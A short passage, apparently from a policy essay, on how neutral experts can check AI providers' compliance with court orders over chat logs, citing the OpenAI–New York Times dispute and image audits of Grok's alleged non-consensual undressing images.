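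For an order about known texts, the provider can run the expert's search on the full logs and release only the number of matches and the matching passages. OpenAI made a similar offer in the New York Times case, but it was less convincing because OpenAI would have chosen what was relevant, and the newspapers had legitimate questions about the other conversations. If a neutral expert controls the search, the provider no longer makes that choice, and an order limited to whether nine songs appear gives no reason to examine the other conversations.

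Compliance is harder to check when an order concerns images. An expert who checks whether Grok undressed people without consent has to look at some of the pictures, and each viewing intrudes further on the person shown. Storing the pictures for an audit may be illegal if they show children. In those cases the provider should keep the request, the time and the classifier's scores, and leave any review of the images to the police or another body with legal authority to hold them.
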